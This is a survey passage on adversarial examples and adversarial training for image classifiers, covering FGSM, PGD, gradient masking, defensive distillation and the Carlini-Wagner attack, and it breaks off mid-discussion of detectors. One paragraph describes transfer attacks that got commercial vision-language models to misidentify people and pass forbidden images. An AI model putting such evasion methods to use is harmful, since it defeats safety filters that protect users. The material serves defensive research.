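# Adversarial training for deep networks and its limits

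## Background: adversarial examples, attackers and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a method for making a neural network harder to fool. During training, an attack program alters each example to make the network answer wrongly, and the network then trains on the altered example with the correct label. The method addresses a weakness that two research groups reported in 2013. A network that classifies ordinary inputs accurately can misclassify an input, often with high confidence, after an attacker changes it by an amount too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. Most of what they know about the problem comes from image classifiers.

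### The classifier and its gradient

An image classifier takes an image $x$, represented as a list of numbers, and returns one score per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. A grey image of 28 × 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, and a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 values, since every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The classifier's parameters $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how it computes the scores.

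Training uses a loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, to measure how wrong an answer is, where $y$ is the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to $y$. It is near zero when that probability is near one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes with each parameter, and training takes many small steps in the opposite direction.

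The same calculation also gives the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, which has one entry for every pixel value. A positive entry means that raising that value raises the loss. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss, but an attacker keeps them fixed and changes the image to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one full-size step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) does it in many small steps.

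Nearly all the experiments use one of four public datasets. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. CIFAR-100 has 60,000 photographs of the same size in 100 classes. ImageNet, in its usual form, has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### The discovery

Attacks on learning systems are older than deep learning. Spammers reworded their mail to get past filters, and *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) traces the academic study of such attacks to research on spam filtering. Using the gradient to attack classifiers of almost any type was new in 2013.

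In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, the online version of a 2013 conference paper, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) first attacked a classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. They altered an image of a 3 by following the gradient of the classifier's score until it was classified as a 7, though it only weakly resembled one. They then attacked a detector of malicious PDF files based on keyword counts. They only allowed the attack to add keywords, because an attacker can do this easily but can hardly remove any without corrupting the file. Five to ten additions almost always got a malicious file past a linear detector. The attack did only slightly worse when the attacker could not look inside the detector and had to train a substitute on 100 files.

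Neural networks seemed much safer in this test because the attack often failed to find adversarial examples that existed. The network's score was almost flat far from its decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled early. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, the attack succeeded far more often.

The second group worked on deep networks and gave the phenomenon its name. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change $r$ that makes a classifier $f$ give a chosen wrong label $l$ while the result remains a valid image:

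$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m .$$

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that, for every network and image tested, a tiny change to the image could make the network misclassify it. One figure shows ordinary photographs that the image classifier AlexNet labelled "ostrich" after each was altered invisibly.

Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. People could hardly read the result, yet a network still classified 51% of the digits correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero.

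They also found that an adversarial example computed on one network often fools another, even one trained on different data. The error rate varied widely. Examples made for one linear classifier caused an error rate of 87% in a similar one, while between two small neural networks of different widths the rates were 7% in one direction and 20% in the other. Larger random noise caused no errors in those two networks.

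### Why small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as rare pockets in the space of images, which random sampling would almost never hit. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simpler explanation, in which the effects of many small changes to the input add up to a large change in the network's output.

If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, an attacker can raise the score by moving each input by 0.02 in the direction of its weight's sign. Each move adds 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 to the score, so together they add 2, which can easily be enough to change the answer. In general the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of each move, $m$ the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of inputs. If the moves are in random directions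 instead, most of them cancel and the total is typically about $0.002 \times \sqrt{1000}$, or 0.06, which is why random noise is a poor attack. Images are easy targets because they have many inputs, and the change in score grows with $n$ even when $\epsilon$ stays the same, as long as the weights do not shrink to compensate.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Moving every pixel by 0.25 in the direction of the weights raised the error rate to 99%. For a deep network, the input gradient replaces the weights, and they argued that modern networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work.

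That last step has not held up in its strict form. The common kinds of network are made of linear pieces, and the strict form requires an image and its adversarial version to lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that the FGSM direction crosses more pieces than a random direction does. Linearity is therefore not a full explanation, although small aligned changes still accumulate if the slope varies along the way but mostly keeps its sign.

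There are several competing explanations. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks rely on patterns that predict the label well but that people cannot perceive, so an attacker can change the pattern without changing what a person sees. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) objects that robust networks do more than ignore particular patterns, because the whole set of inputs they accept as one class has far fewer dimensions. Other theorists derive adversarial examples from the geometry of high-dimensional space alone. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tested that idea on purpose-built image datasets and found that vulnerability rises with the number of input dimensions, but that the data violate key assumptions of the theorems. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*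 (2025) describes the field as having settled on a mixture of causes, which seems a fair reading. Adversarial training needs only a way to find the examples, so it does not depend on which explanation is right.

### Norms and budgets

A limit on the norm of the change to an input puts a number on "too small to notice". If $\delta$ is the list of changes to an input, its L∞ norm is the largest single change, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, and its L2 norm is its straight-line length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest norm allowed.

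The most common budget is 8/255 in the L∞ norm. Digital images usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker shift each value by at most 8 steps. A red value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. On a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker may shift all 3,072 values at once, each up or down independently. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows a little more than 2 steps per value if spread evenly over the same image, but the attacker may also use it all to move a single value by 127 steps.

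*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, fixed these two budgets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and set 4/255 in the L∞ norm for ImageNet. The budgets are meant to be small enough that no allowed change alters the true label. Goodfellow and colleagues had started from a stricter idea, that a classifier should ignore changes smaller than the 1/255 precision of the image file. A budget of 8/255 is eight times that and relies on a judgement about human perception.

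Real attackers don't have to stay within such a budget. Someone disguising malware, for example, can change any number of bytes as long as the program still runs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that norm budgets match real threats badly, but defend them because they make robustness claims precise enough to refute, and because a model that fails under a small budget will almost certainly fail against a less constrained attacker. However, robustness within a small budget does not guarantee robustness against such an attacker.

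### What the attacker wants and knows

The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what an attacker is allowed to change, what they know and what they want. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, organizes its official terminology for the field in much the same way. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a specific one (a targeted attack), which is harder to produce.

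Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack uses full knowledge, including the parameters, so it can compute the input gradient directly. A black-box attack has only the model's outputs or a substitute model. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on a substitute and then uses them on the real target. A robustness figure is close to meaningless without a threat model, because accuracy depends on the kind of attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, reported that their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against transfer attacks.

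Transfer attacks are weaker, but they can be used against systems whose makers publish nothing. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran plain PGD, a technique about ten years old, on freely available image encoders. They sent the resulting images to six commercial models that answer questions about images, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Over hundreds of attempts to make the models misidentify a person or pass forbidden images, the success rate ranged from 22% to 100%, depending on the model and the task.

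### Why a failed attack proves little

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Evaluators therefore run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly.

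Suppose a model classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly, and an attack then changes its answer on 4,000 of those. Clean accuracy is 90% and measured robust accuracy is 50%. The 4,000 changed answers are proven failures, but the other 5,000 images may still be vulnerable to a different attack, or to the same attack with different settings. If a better attack breaks another 500, measured robust accuracy drops to 45%, even though the model hasn't changed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and new attacks can only lower it. Random testing is even weaker. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

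A certified defence works from the other side. It comes with a proof that no change within the budget can alter the answer on a given image, whatever attack anyone invents. As *Position* (2025) explains, one family of methods gets there by pushing intervals of possible values through the network, layer by layer; another, randomized smoothing, gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. If a certificate covers 3,000 of the 10,000 images in the example, then

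$$30\% \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; 45\% .$$

Certificates apply only to the specific images checked, not to new ones. The lower bounds they give also tend to fall well below the true value, especially for networks not trained for certification, which is why RobustBench reports only the upper bound.

### Adaptive attacks

A weak attack gives a loose upper bound, and a standard attack may fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, as Biggio's stalled PDF attack did. Researchers therefore ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed to break a particular defence after it is complete and with full knowledge of how it works.

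The demand comes from Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, by which a system must stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. Carlini and colleagues add that existing attacks and their default settings were developed against existing defences, so their failure against a new defence is weak evidence that it is robust. A defender may still keep some things secret, provided that they are easy to replace and that an attacker cannot work them out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn fresh for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction. Making an attack take more effort does not count as protection either. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives the example of a defence that lengthens an attack from one second to ten, which adds no robustness.

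*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defences were tested against an adaptive attack in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020.

The rule also applies to a criticism of the standard budget. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong because simple detectors identify the altered images almost perfectly. That result holds when the attacker ignores the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool it and the classifier at once, for instance by matching the altered image's internal representation to that of a natural image from another class. Tramèr and colleagues found this technique effective against many detection defences.

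## 2014–2017: From single-step training to the min-max formulation

Because the network's parameters change throughout training, adversarial training keeps needing new adversarial examples, so it is practical only with a fast attack. Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training data in 2013, but their attack had to solve a slow optimization problem for each image, which made it hard to experiment. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a year later, needs only one gradient per image.

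### The first fast method

FGSM treats the loss as if it were linear near the image. For a small change $\delta$,

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i \delta_i\,(\nabla_x L)_i .$$

Under an L∞ budget, each $\delta_i$ can lie anywhere between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The sum is largest when every $\delta_i$ has full size and the same sign as its gradient entry, so the attack outputs

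$$x_{\text{FGSM}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)) .$$

The single-step attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry. With a budget of 8/255, an entry of 0.003 raises its pixel value by 8 steps, and an entry of −0.0001 lowers its pixel value by the same amount. This is the worst change within the budget for a two-class linear classifier, but only an approximation for a deep network, more accurate the closer the loss is to linear within the budget.

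Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of the losses on the original image and its FGSM version, recomputing the FGSM version as the parameters changed. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a perturbation budget of 0.25, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples and an adversarially trained one misclassified 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size had almost no effect, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. The best adversarially trained networks also misclassified slightly fewer unaltered digits, about 0.78% compared with 0.94%.

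These figures come from the same attack used in training. FGSM examples computed on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained network 19.6% of the time, more often than examples computed on the adversarially trained network itself. This should have raised suspicion, because a white-box attack that does worse than a transfer attack is probably a poor one.

### Why single-step training failed

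Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to ImageNet, using 50 machines. They replaced half of each batch of 32 images with adversarial versions, which they made with a variant of FGSM that moves each image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. They drew the budget at random for each image, up to 16/255, because a network trained at one fixed budget became robust only at that budget.

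Against this attack at 16/255, accuracy rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They then ran the same attack in about 20 small steps, computing a new gradient at each one. Accuracy fell to 1.5%, hardly better than the 0.7% of an ordinary network. Training on these iterated attacks added no robustness and significantly reduced clean accuracy. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

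Kurakin and colleagues also noticed that networks trained on FGSM examples classified FGSM images more accurately than unaltered ones, an effect they named label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, and the change is so simple and predictable that a network can learn to infer the label from it. In their experiments, the effect vanished when the attack did not use the correct label or took many steps. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the effect even when the attack does not use the correct label, and suggests instead that it occurs because a move in the attack's direction can lower the loss after single-step training.

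Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, gave a more general explanation of the failure. Single-step training minimizes the loss at the one point where the attack lands, and a network can achieve a low loss there in two ways. Its loss may be low everywhere within the budget, which is the aim. Or its loss may curve so sharply near each image that the gradient there is misleading, in which case

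$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) .$$

The attack then produces a harmless point even though harmful ones remain nearby. This lowers the training loss just as real robustness would, so training can end up weakening the attack instead of strengthening the network.

Tramèr and colleagues found this curvature in Kurakin's adversarially trained ImageNet network. The single-step attack reached about 19% of an iterated attack's loss on an ordinary network of the same design, and 7% on the trained one. The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, so its loss was not flat near the images, but the gradients pointed in poor directions for an attack.

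Tramèr and colleagues exposed the weakness with a simple change to the attack. They first moved every pixel value up or down at random by half the budget, then computed the gradient at the new point and used the other half for a signed step. The error rate on Kurakin's network rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. Using the gradient for both steps raised it to only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than a gradient step. Examples computed on an undefended network also beat the original white-box attack, with an error rate of 36.3%, repeating the odd result on MNIST. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it later misled the designers of many other defences.

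Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the adversarial examples from other networks whose parameters stay fixed. Training cannot weaken these attacks, so the network has to learn to resist them. Tramèr and colleagues tested the result with transfer attacks from networks not used in training. The worst error rate fell from 40.8% to 34.0% for one design and from 34.5% to 27.0% for a larger one. White-box attacks with several steps, or with the random first step, still succeeded about as often as before.

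The larger network came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could not see the defences. A different defence eventually won, with an accuracy of 95.3% averaged over all attacks but 11.8% in the worst case.

### The worst case as the training objective

Single-step training failed because it used a poor attack in place of the worst case. Mądry and colleagues started from the worst case itself and defined the goal of training as

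$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, to find the most damaging change to each image. The outer minimization is the defender's, to find parameters that keep the loss low even after that change. In this formulation FGSM is a crude method for the inner problem.

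Mądry and colleagues trace the min-max idea to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1940s studied decision rules that minimize the maximum risk. Two groups had already applied it to neural networks. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, stated the same objective for a set of training images. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, derived it from robust optimization, the study of solutions that stay good when the data vary within a stated set.

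Both groups solved the inner problem with one step on a linear approximation, which under an L∞ budget is FGSM. Their objective was sound, but their training was open to the failure that Tramèr and colleagues later described. Mądry and colleagues also point out that Shaham and colleagues tested only against FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, any budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label reliably.

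A small $\rho$ would guarantee that an attacker limited to the budget can fool the network on only a small share of images. A network that misclassifies an image gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy loss is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the highest loss within the budget is below 0.69, no allowed change can fool the network on that image. An attacker can therefore fool the network on at most a share $\rho / 0.69$ of all images. If $\rho$ were 0.07, that share would be about 10%.

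Training with an attack does not provide this guarantee, because nobody can compute the inner maximum for a large network. Training minimizes the loss at the points the attack finds, which is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. It also uses only training images, whereas the guarantee concerns the average over new ones.

### The training loop

Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats the update

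$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$, the projection, returns the image to the allowed set. For each batch of training images, the program does the following:

1. It shifts every pixel value by a random amount within the budget.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss at the current altered image and moves each pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
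3. It returns any value that has left the budget, or the range of valid pixel values, to the nearest allowed value. It then repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
4. It computes the gradient with respect to the parameters at the final altered image, paired with the correct label, and updates the parameters to lower the loss there.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8, a step size of 2 and seven steps, all in units of 1/255. If the random start adds 3 to a pixel value of 120 and the gradient for that pixel stays positive, the first two steps increase the change to 5 and then 7. The third would make it 9, which exceeds the budget, so the projection sets it to 8, giving a pixel value of 128. The image's other 3,071 values have also changed, so the gradient for this pixel may now be negative, in which case the next step reduces the change to 6. FGSM would have chosen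 +8 or −8 from a single gradient at the original image.

Mądry and colleagues trained their networks only on altered images, while Goodfellow and Kurakin had mixed altered and unaltered ones. Mądry's group ran PGD from one random start per image, since the next pass over the data would draw a new start anyway.

### How well PGD solves the inner problem

PGD can get stuck at a local maximum, a point where the loss is higher than at all nearby points but lower than at some distant one. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts within the budget around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different maxima, about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them, and no run reached a much higher loss. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although the loss was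 far lower for the adversarially trained ones.

From this they conjectured that PGD is a universal first-order attack, meaning that no attack using gradients of the loss will find much higher maxima. A network that resists PGD should then resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that much higher isolated maxima might exist, but argued that an attacker using gradients would have trouble finding them. The argument resembles one in cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it.

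### Danskin's theorem and its conditions

Step 4 of the loop treats the altered image as an ordinary, fixed training example. However, the worst change $\delta^*$ depends on the parameters, so the gradient of the worst-case loss might also need a term for how $\delta^*$ moves when the parameters change. Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, gives conditions under which no such term is necessary. If the loss is continuously differentiable in $\theta$ and only one change $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

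$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y) .$$

Huang and colleagues had proved a similar statement for almost all parameter values. It means a program can find the worst altered image and then train on it in the usual way.

Deep networks do not meet these conditions. Many of their components have kinks, where the slope jumps from one value to another, but Mądry and colleagues argued that training will almost never land exactly on one. PGD may also find only a local maximum. They argued that this is still the global maximum of some smaller region, so the update makes progress against the attacks in that region.

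Later papers judged this differently. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) accepts that the theorem does not strictly apply but observes that the training works well in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the gradient computed at a point that is not a true maximum can be zero, so the parameters stop changing even though the worst-case loss could still fall.

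When several changes to an image tie for the highest loss, a step against the gradient at one of them can raise the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which this happens at any learning rate. Mądry and colleagues had concluded from Danskin's theorem that such a step lowers the worst-case loss, whichever of the tied changes is used.

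Suppose, for example, that a model has two parameters and that two altered images tie for the highest loss. The first image's loss has gradient (3, 1) and the second's has gradient (−2, 1). A step against the first gradient with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the parameters by (−0.3, −0.1). The first loss falls by 1.0, but the second rises by 0.5, so the worst-case loss rises. Lowering only the second parameter would have reduced both losses. The original proof showed that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and concluded that it falls in the opposite direction, but when there is a tie, it can rise in both directions.

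Exact ties are probably rare in real networks, but near-ties may not be, since the 100,000 restarts found many distant maxima with almost equal loss. Near such a tie, a parameter update of ordinary size could have the same effect. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2023) that alternating between the best attack and the best response may never converge, even for a linear classifier. The evidence for the training loop is therefore mostly experimental. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on PGD examples fall steadily during training, which shows that the updates worked against the attack used in training.

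### What the networks achieved

Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways and ran white-box attacks on each version at a budget of 8/255. The table gives each version's accuracy.

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

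The network trained on FGSM examples was more accurate on FGSM images than on unaltered ones, which is a sign of label leaking. It had no robustness to PGD. FGSM with a random first step, the attack that exposed Kurakin's ImageNet network, did not reveal this weakness, because the network was still 95.0% accurate under it. Mądry and colleagues note that FGSM can be a reasonable training attack at smaller budgets, where the loss is often close to linear.

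Training on PGD examples gave 45.8% accuracy under the strongest attack in the table, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about eight percentage points. They called the 45.8% accuracy significant but "still far from satisfactory", and later networks have improved on it considerably.

On MNIST the results were much better. With a budget of 0.3 and 40 PGD steps in training, the network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack, with 100 steps and 20 restarts. This is weak evidence of how well the method works on photographs, because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 removes any change smaller than 0.5 from such pixels, and Tramèr and colleagues report that this gives similar robustness without adversarial training.

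The trained network had learned a related technique. Only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer were active, and each cut off pixel values below a threshold. When Mądry and colleagues tried to build the network's techniques into models by hand, PGD fooled those models on every test image. Thresholds alone were therefore not enough in their design, and they could not reproduce the combination that the network had learned through adversarial training.

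Network size mattered too, because a robust classifier has to give the same answer throughout a small box around each image, and separating boxes takes a more complicated boundary than separating points. Very small MNIST networks trained on PGD examples gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training worked well for them. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times as wide recovered much of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training, raising it from 79.4% to 87.3%, but raised accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

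Since a better attack could lower all these figures, Mądry and colleagues published their code and publicly challenged other researchers to attack their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. At the time, few researchers had opened their defences to attack in this way.

### Is PGD a universal attack?

The conjecture holds up better for networks trained with PGD than for defences in general. On the CIFAR-10 network, an attack with a different loss function left 46.8% accuracy, close to the 45.8% under PGD. On MNIST, however, one run of 40 steps left 93.2% accuracy, and the longer attack with restarts reduced this to 89.3%. The single run therefore missed adversarial examples for some images that PGD could find with more steps and restarts, even though the loss values had looked so uniform in the restart experiment. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) goes further and claims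 that training on multi-step attacks still suffers from the failure that Tramèr and colleagues found in single-step training.

PGD is a much less reliable test of defences that mask gradients, because these defences can resist PGD and still be easy to fool with other attacks. Evaluators later adopted AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, instead of relying on PGD alone.

### The cost of each training step

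In ordinary training, each update requires one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. PGD adds another pair of passes for every attack step, so an update takes eight pairs with seven steps and 41 pairs with the 40 steps used on MNIST. Shaham and colleagues, who used a single attack step, expected training to take twice as long as usual.

Measured training times are close to these counts. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget, using two graphics processors. Ordinary training took 1.2 hours, compared with 2.9 hours with one attack step and 9.1 hours with seven. On a subset of ImageNet with about 258,000 training images, using seven steps raised the time from 17.7 to 127.5 hours. This sevenfold increase in training time led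 researchers to return to single-step attacks with a random start. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) notes that one such method could compete with PGD training, but only with certain step sizes and network designs.

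## 2016–2019: Defences that hid the gradient, and the attacks that broke them

PGD training took seven times as much computation as standard training, which made defences that needed less attractive. Researchers proposed many of them in these years, and several appeared far stronger than adversarial training. Most of the defences in this section failed against attacks designed for them, often because they had obscured the gradient attackers used without removing the adversarial examples.

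### Defensive distillation

The best known early case needs no attack program. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) adapted distillation, a technique for transferring what a large network has learned to a smaller one. In the paper's version, both networks are the same size.

A classifier first computes one raw score per class, called a logit and written $Z_i$ for class $i$. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

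$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)/T}} .$$

The number $T$ is the temperature. It is normally 1, and higher values make the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it assigns to each training image. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on these probabilities instead of the original labels, at the same temperature.
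4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues reasoned that an attacker must change the input more where the gradient is smaller. If the logits stay fixed, raising $T$ shrinks the gradient of the probabilities. They expected the second network to keep this low sensitivity after $T$ returned to 1, though they acknowledged that the claim needed further analysis.

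Their tests seemed to confirm it. They used an attack that changes a few pixels, up to 112, by a large amount to produce a chosen wrong class. Distillation reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while changing clean accuracy by less than 1.4 percentage points. The average gradient was smaller than $10^{-40}$ for 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without distillation, and for 7,908 with distillation at a temperature of 100. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) added in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped FGSM.

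### Why the gradients were near zero

The expectation about step 4 was wrong because the logits do not stay fixed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that a network trained at $T = 100$ can make up for the division by learning logits 100 times larger. They found that the summed absolute values of the logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in a distilled one. At a temperature of 1, these large logits are no longer scaled down.

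If the correct logit in a two-class network leads by 5, the wrong class has a probability of about 0.007. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit has the same magnitude as that probability, which is small but usable. If distillation raises the lead to 500, the probability of the wrong class falls to about $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. The probability of the correct class is then exactly 1 and the gradient exactly 0, so an attack that follows the gradient never changes the original image.

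Carlini and Wagner fixed the attack by dividing the logits by $T$ again while computing it. With this and two smaller changes, the attack against a distilled network produced the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images and changed 36 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images for an ordinary network and needed 45 pixels, so distillation had added no protection. Dividing the logits did not make FGSM work on distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

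### The Carlini-Wagner attack

A month later the same two researchers published a more general attack that needs no knowledge of the temperature. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searched for the smallest successful change instead of the worst change within a budget:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

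Here $t$ is the class the attacker wants, and $f$ measures how far its logit is below the highest other logit. If the gap is 300, $f$ is 300, and the gradient of $f$ does not vanish as the gradient of a probability would. Once class $t$ has the highest logit, $f$ is negative, and the attack stops increasing the lead when it reaches $\kappa$. A larger $\kappa$ gives examples that the network misclassifies with high confidence, and these transfer better to other networks.

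The constant $c$ sets the trade-off between keeping the change small and fooling the network, and the attack finds a suitable value by repeated search. The attack also writes each pixel value as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, so it can vary $w$ freely and still produce a valid image without clipping.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions and found that the worst produced changes to the image about three times as large as the best. The worst was cross-entropy, the most common choice in earlier attacks. Its gradient was about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and about $\tfrac12$ near the adversarial example. A value of $c$, the weight on the loss, that was large enough to start the search was therefore up to a million times too large later on, when the size of the change had little effect on the search.

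The attack succeeded against distilled networks on every image tested, in all three norms. When the target was a randomly chosen wrong class, distillation raised the average L2 change needed from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. That slightly understates the CIFAR-10 result, where the necessary change nearly doubled, but 0.60 is still close to the budget of 0.5 that RobustBench later adopted.

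### Ten detectors

Because classifying adversarial examples correctly had proved difficult, other researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such methods from seven papers. They considered an attacker who does not know a detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its design but has to train a copy.

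Even against the first attacker, six of the ten did worse than their designers believed, because the designers had tested them on weak attacks. One method attached a second network to the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier. It detected 99% of the examples from simple attacks such as FGSM, but against the Carlini-Wagner attack it detected 81% and rejected 28% of natural images.

An attacker who knows the detector has to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner merged them into a single classifier with one extra class for "adversarial". If $Z_F$ are the classifier's logits and $Z_D$ is the detector's score, positive for inputs it considers adversarial, the extra class has the logit

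$$(Z_D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j .$$

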